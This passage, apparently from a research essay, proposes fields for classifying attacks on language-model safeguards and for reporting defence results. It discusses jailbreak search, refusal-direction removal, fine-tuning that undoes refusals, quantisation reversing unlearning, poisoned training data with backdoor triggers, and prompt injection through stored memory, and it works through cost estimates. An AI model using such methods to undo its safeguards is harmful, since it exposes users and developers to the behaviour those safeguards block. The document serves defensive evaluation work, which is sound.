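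Compression causes a different problem because it can undo unlearning without an attacker. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, and quantisation then rounds it to the nearest tenth. The result is 0.3 with or without unlearning. If this happens to enough of the weights that unlearning changed, the forgotten knowledge can return. The user may only want to run the model on a small computer. Attackers can also exploit quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that a model can look harmless at full precision and become harmful once someone compresses it.

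An attacker can also release a model whose planted behaviour appears only after a user fine-tunes it. In this case, the attacker and the user both change the weights at different times, but only the attacker intends harm.

Even an ordinary backdoor involves two surfaces. The attacker first changes the training data, and later someone puts the trigger in the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the predictive AI literature that require control of both training and test data. Labeling a backdoor only as a training-data attack would hide the second step, when an input filter might still stop it.

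### Fields for a common scheme

A better scheme would describe each attack with several fields. The seven proposed here draw on the existing taxonomies and the experiments on transfer, and are not an established standard. They would be recorded in addition to the attacker's goal, which NIST's taxonomy already includes.

The first field lists, in order, what the attack changes, so that a backdoor can have two entries. The second records when in the model's lifecycle the change happens, which limits the defences a developer can still use.

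The third field records who makes the change and what access they have. It should separate the access needed to develop an attack from the access needed to use it. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker can search for a prompt on a model with public weights and then use it on a closed one. GCG needs gradients during the search, but anyone can paste the finished prompt into a chat window. Access can also grow during an attack. Someone who extracts a closed model's parameters through queries can then use methods that require knowing the weights.

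The fourth field is the resources the attack requires. The fifth is whether the attack works on many inputs or only one, which determines whether an attacker can spread those resources over many uses. Suppose a universal prompt takes 1,000 model runs to find and then works on every request, while a separate search takes 50 runs per request. For 5 requests, separate searches take fewer runs, 250 in total. For 500 requests, they take 25,000, far more than the universal prompt. A defence that eliminated universal prompts but left separate searches unaffected would therefore hinder an attacker with 500 requests much more than one with 5.

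The sixth field records whether the effect persists, which the attack surface alone doesn't determine. Most prompts stop having an effect when the conversation ends, and an edit to the weights lasts until someone replaces them. But Invicti notes that an instruction planted in an application's long-term memory or document store can affect every later session that reads it. Backdoors fade at different rates under further training, so their entries should give the amount of later training as well as whether the effect persists.

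The last field records whether the safeguard suppresses a capability or removes it, which determines whether the attacker has to unlock the capability or supply it. An evaluator who isn't sure could enter "claimed removal" until relearning tests support the claim.

### Costs in different units

Attacker effort is the hardest of these fields to fill in because researchers measure it in queries for prompt attacks, gradient steps or examples for fine-tuning, and documents for poisoning.

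Even two attacks measured in the same unit can involve different amounts of work. Sixteen training steps on batches of 8 examples process 128 examples, while sixteen steps on batches of 64 process 1,024. Queries vary too. In discussing how attackers can run up a provider's bills, HackerDNA notes that one request to a reasoning model or an agent can set off many further calls.

Compute is one possible common unit for comparing attacks, though it may not be a good one. As a rule of thumb, a language model uses about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 for each token it trains on. A prompt attack that makes 1,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each on a model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Fine-tuning the same model for one pass over 128 examples of 500 tokens each needs about 3.1 × 10¹⁵, or a fifth as many.

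Measuring an attack by compute alone leaves out some of the most important costs. At a GPU rental price of $3 an hour, O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack would cost about $100 to run, far less than producing the documents it needs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker pays to write the documents and get them into the dataset, while the developer pays for the training.

Attackers can also face limits on access that money doesn't remove. Vassilev and colleagues list query caps and bans on suspicious users among possible defences for hosted models. An attack that needs 10,000 queries may therefore be impractical against a model defended this way, even if each query costs almost nothing.

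A single figure for the effort an attack takes would have to weight queries, examples, compute and skilled labour against each other, and the right weights depend on the attacker. It would be better to report the four side by side, with the resources needed to develop an attack listed separately from those needed to reuse it. One attack is then clearly easier than another only if it needs less of at least one resource and no more of any other. Many pairs of attacks would have no clear order, which is accurate because attackers have different resources.

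### Six attacks in the scheme

The table applies the seven fields to six kinds of attack. The entries describe typical cases.

| Attack | What changes | When | Who, and with what access | Main costs | Inputs affected | Persistence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from an automated search | Input | After deployment | A user who can send queries, often with another model's weights for the search | Many model runs | One request or many | Usually ends with the conversation | Suppression |
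| Document that supplies missing knowledge | Input | After deployment | A user who can send queries | Finding the document | Questions that the document answers | Usually ends with the conversation | Removal |
| Refusal-direction removal | Activations or weights | After release | Anyone with the weights | Sample requests and a short search | Many harmful requests | Permanent only as a weight edit | Suppression |
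| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Weights | After release | Anyone with the weights | A few examples to undo refusals, much more text to restore filtered knowledge | Many requests for refusals, one subject for knowledge | Permanent in the attacker's copy | Either |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Weights, through the customer's data | After deployment | A customer who supplies data while the company trains | Fees, examples and the risk of rejection | Many requests | Until the company withdraws the model | Mostly suppression |
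| Poisoned pre-training data | Training data, then input | Before release, then in use | Anyone whose text the developer collects, then anyone who can enter the trigger | A few hundred documents and no training compute | Inputs with the trigger | Depends on later training | Neither |

The two input attacks in the table happen at the same stage and need the same access to the target, so a taxonomy based on surface and access would group them together. But filtering fails against the document attack, for the reason given in the last column.

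Poisoning doesn't fit the last column because it can add behaviour that no safeguard was suppressing or removing. The scheme would need "planted behaviour" as a third value. It would also need to record what the backdoor does, because safety training removed some of Zhang and colleagues' planted behaviours but not others.

### What a defence report should contain

Researchers could use the same fields to report how well a defence works. Results would be much easier to compare if each report included attacks on all four surfaces, the undefended baseline, a limit on lost utility, and the strength of the attack search. The next table is an attempt at this for circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using results from three separate research groups.

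| Surface | Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers | Strength of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prefilling | 84.9% success | 3.3% success | The developers' own test |
| Activations | Optimised embeddings | 80.4% success | 9.6% success | The developers' own test |
| Activations | Optimised embeddings, stronger search | 100% success, on three models without the defence | 100% success | Any of 20 answers counts |
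| Weights | Malicious attacks in TamperBench, mostly fine-tuning | About 10% refusals | 9–13% refusals | 40 combinations of settings per fine-tuning attack |
| Training data | Backdoor planted before or after hardening | Missing | Missing | Missing |

In this table, the activation results no longer look like strong protection, and the gap for training data is obvious. The existing results are also hard to compare, because the weight result is a refusal rate and the others are success rates. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer, so one kind of rate can't be subtracted from the other. A proper report would use the same judge throughout.

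The undefended baseline should come from the same base model under the same attack, which for training data means the same backdoor.

A taxonomy needs two limits on lost utility, one for damage from the defence and one for damage from the attack, as in TamperBench. The choice of utility test matters as much as where the limit is set, since MT-Bench scores barely reflected the damage that Wertheizer and colleagues found in the circuit-breaker model. A report should therefore test harmless requests close to the subject the defence targets, as well as general ability. It should also give results at more than one limit on the attack's damage, since CRL looked stronger under TamperBench's stricter limit.

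Researchers should describe the strength of the search by stating how many settings they tried, how many answers they generated per request, and whether they adapted the attack to the defence. Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show whether a defence prevents an attack or delays it. Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of a defence to try to break it themselves. They concede that this is difficult and slow, and say many defences look powerful until someone tries an attack the inventors had not foreseen.

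The full report would take a lot of compute. Testing one attack per surface, with 40 settings each, on both a hardened and an undefended model takes 320 runs, and every backdoor run involves training. A small laboratory could test one strong attack per surface with fewer settings and mark what it left out. A company whose customers can only send prompts might object to testing weights. It could leave the weights row empty and explain why, but Che and colleagues argue for tampering tests on closed models, which is a reason to fill it in.

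The report should not combine the rows into a single score. Suppose attacks on defence A succeed 10% of the time through inputs and 80% through weights, and attacks on defence B succeed 30% and 50% of the time. B has the lower average, 40% against 45%, and a company that publishes its weights would probably choose it, but one that keeps them private would probably still choose A. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend plotting defences on both accuracy and robustness, since neither of two defences is better overall if each does better on one measure.

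### Whether one scheme is too coarse

A taxonomy shared by all four surfaces may be too coarse for any real deployment. For example, a hospital might use a hosted model to answer questions from patient records. Its staff can't change the weights or activations, and neither can most of its likely attackers. Those two surfaces and training data mainly concern the company that supplies the model. The inputs include a patient's message, a scanned letter, a database search result and a note the model saved last week. The hospital may trust these to very different degrees. It most needs to know how often attacks through each one succeed, and a single success rate for input attacks would hide that.

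Adding more fields or values doesn't solve this. Four surfaces, three stages, four kinds of access, two values each for persistence and the inputs affected, and three for the safeguard already give 576 combinations before counting costs. Most would be empty, and no one could test them all.

The objection is right that the scheme can't replace an analysis of a particular system. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy also doesn't cover how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system given the attacks they describe. But a coarse scheme can still help people build and compare defences, as long as users can divide its categories further. The hospital could split inputs into messages, documents, search results and saved notes, test each, and still compare the overall input result with the supplier's.

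A hospital can rely on its supplier's test results only if the supplier tested inputs similar to those the hospital handles. If the supplier tested only typed jailbreaks, a low attack success rate is very weak evidence that the model will resist instructions hidden in a scanned letter, even though both are input attacks.
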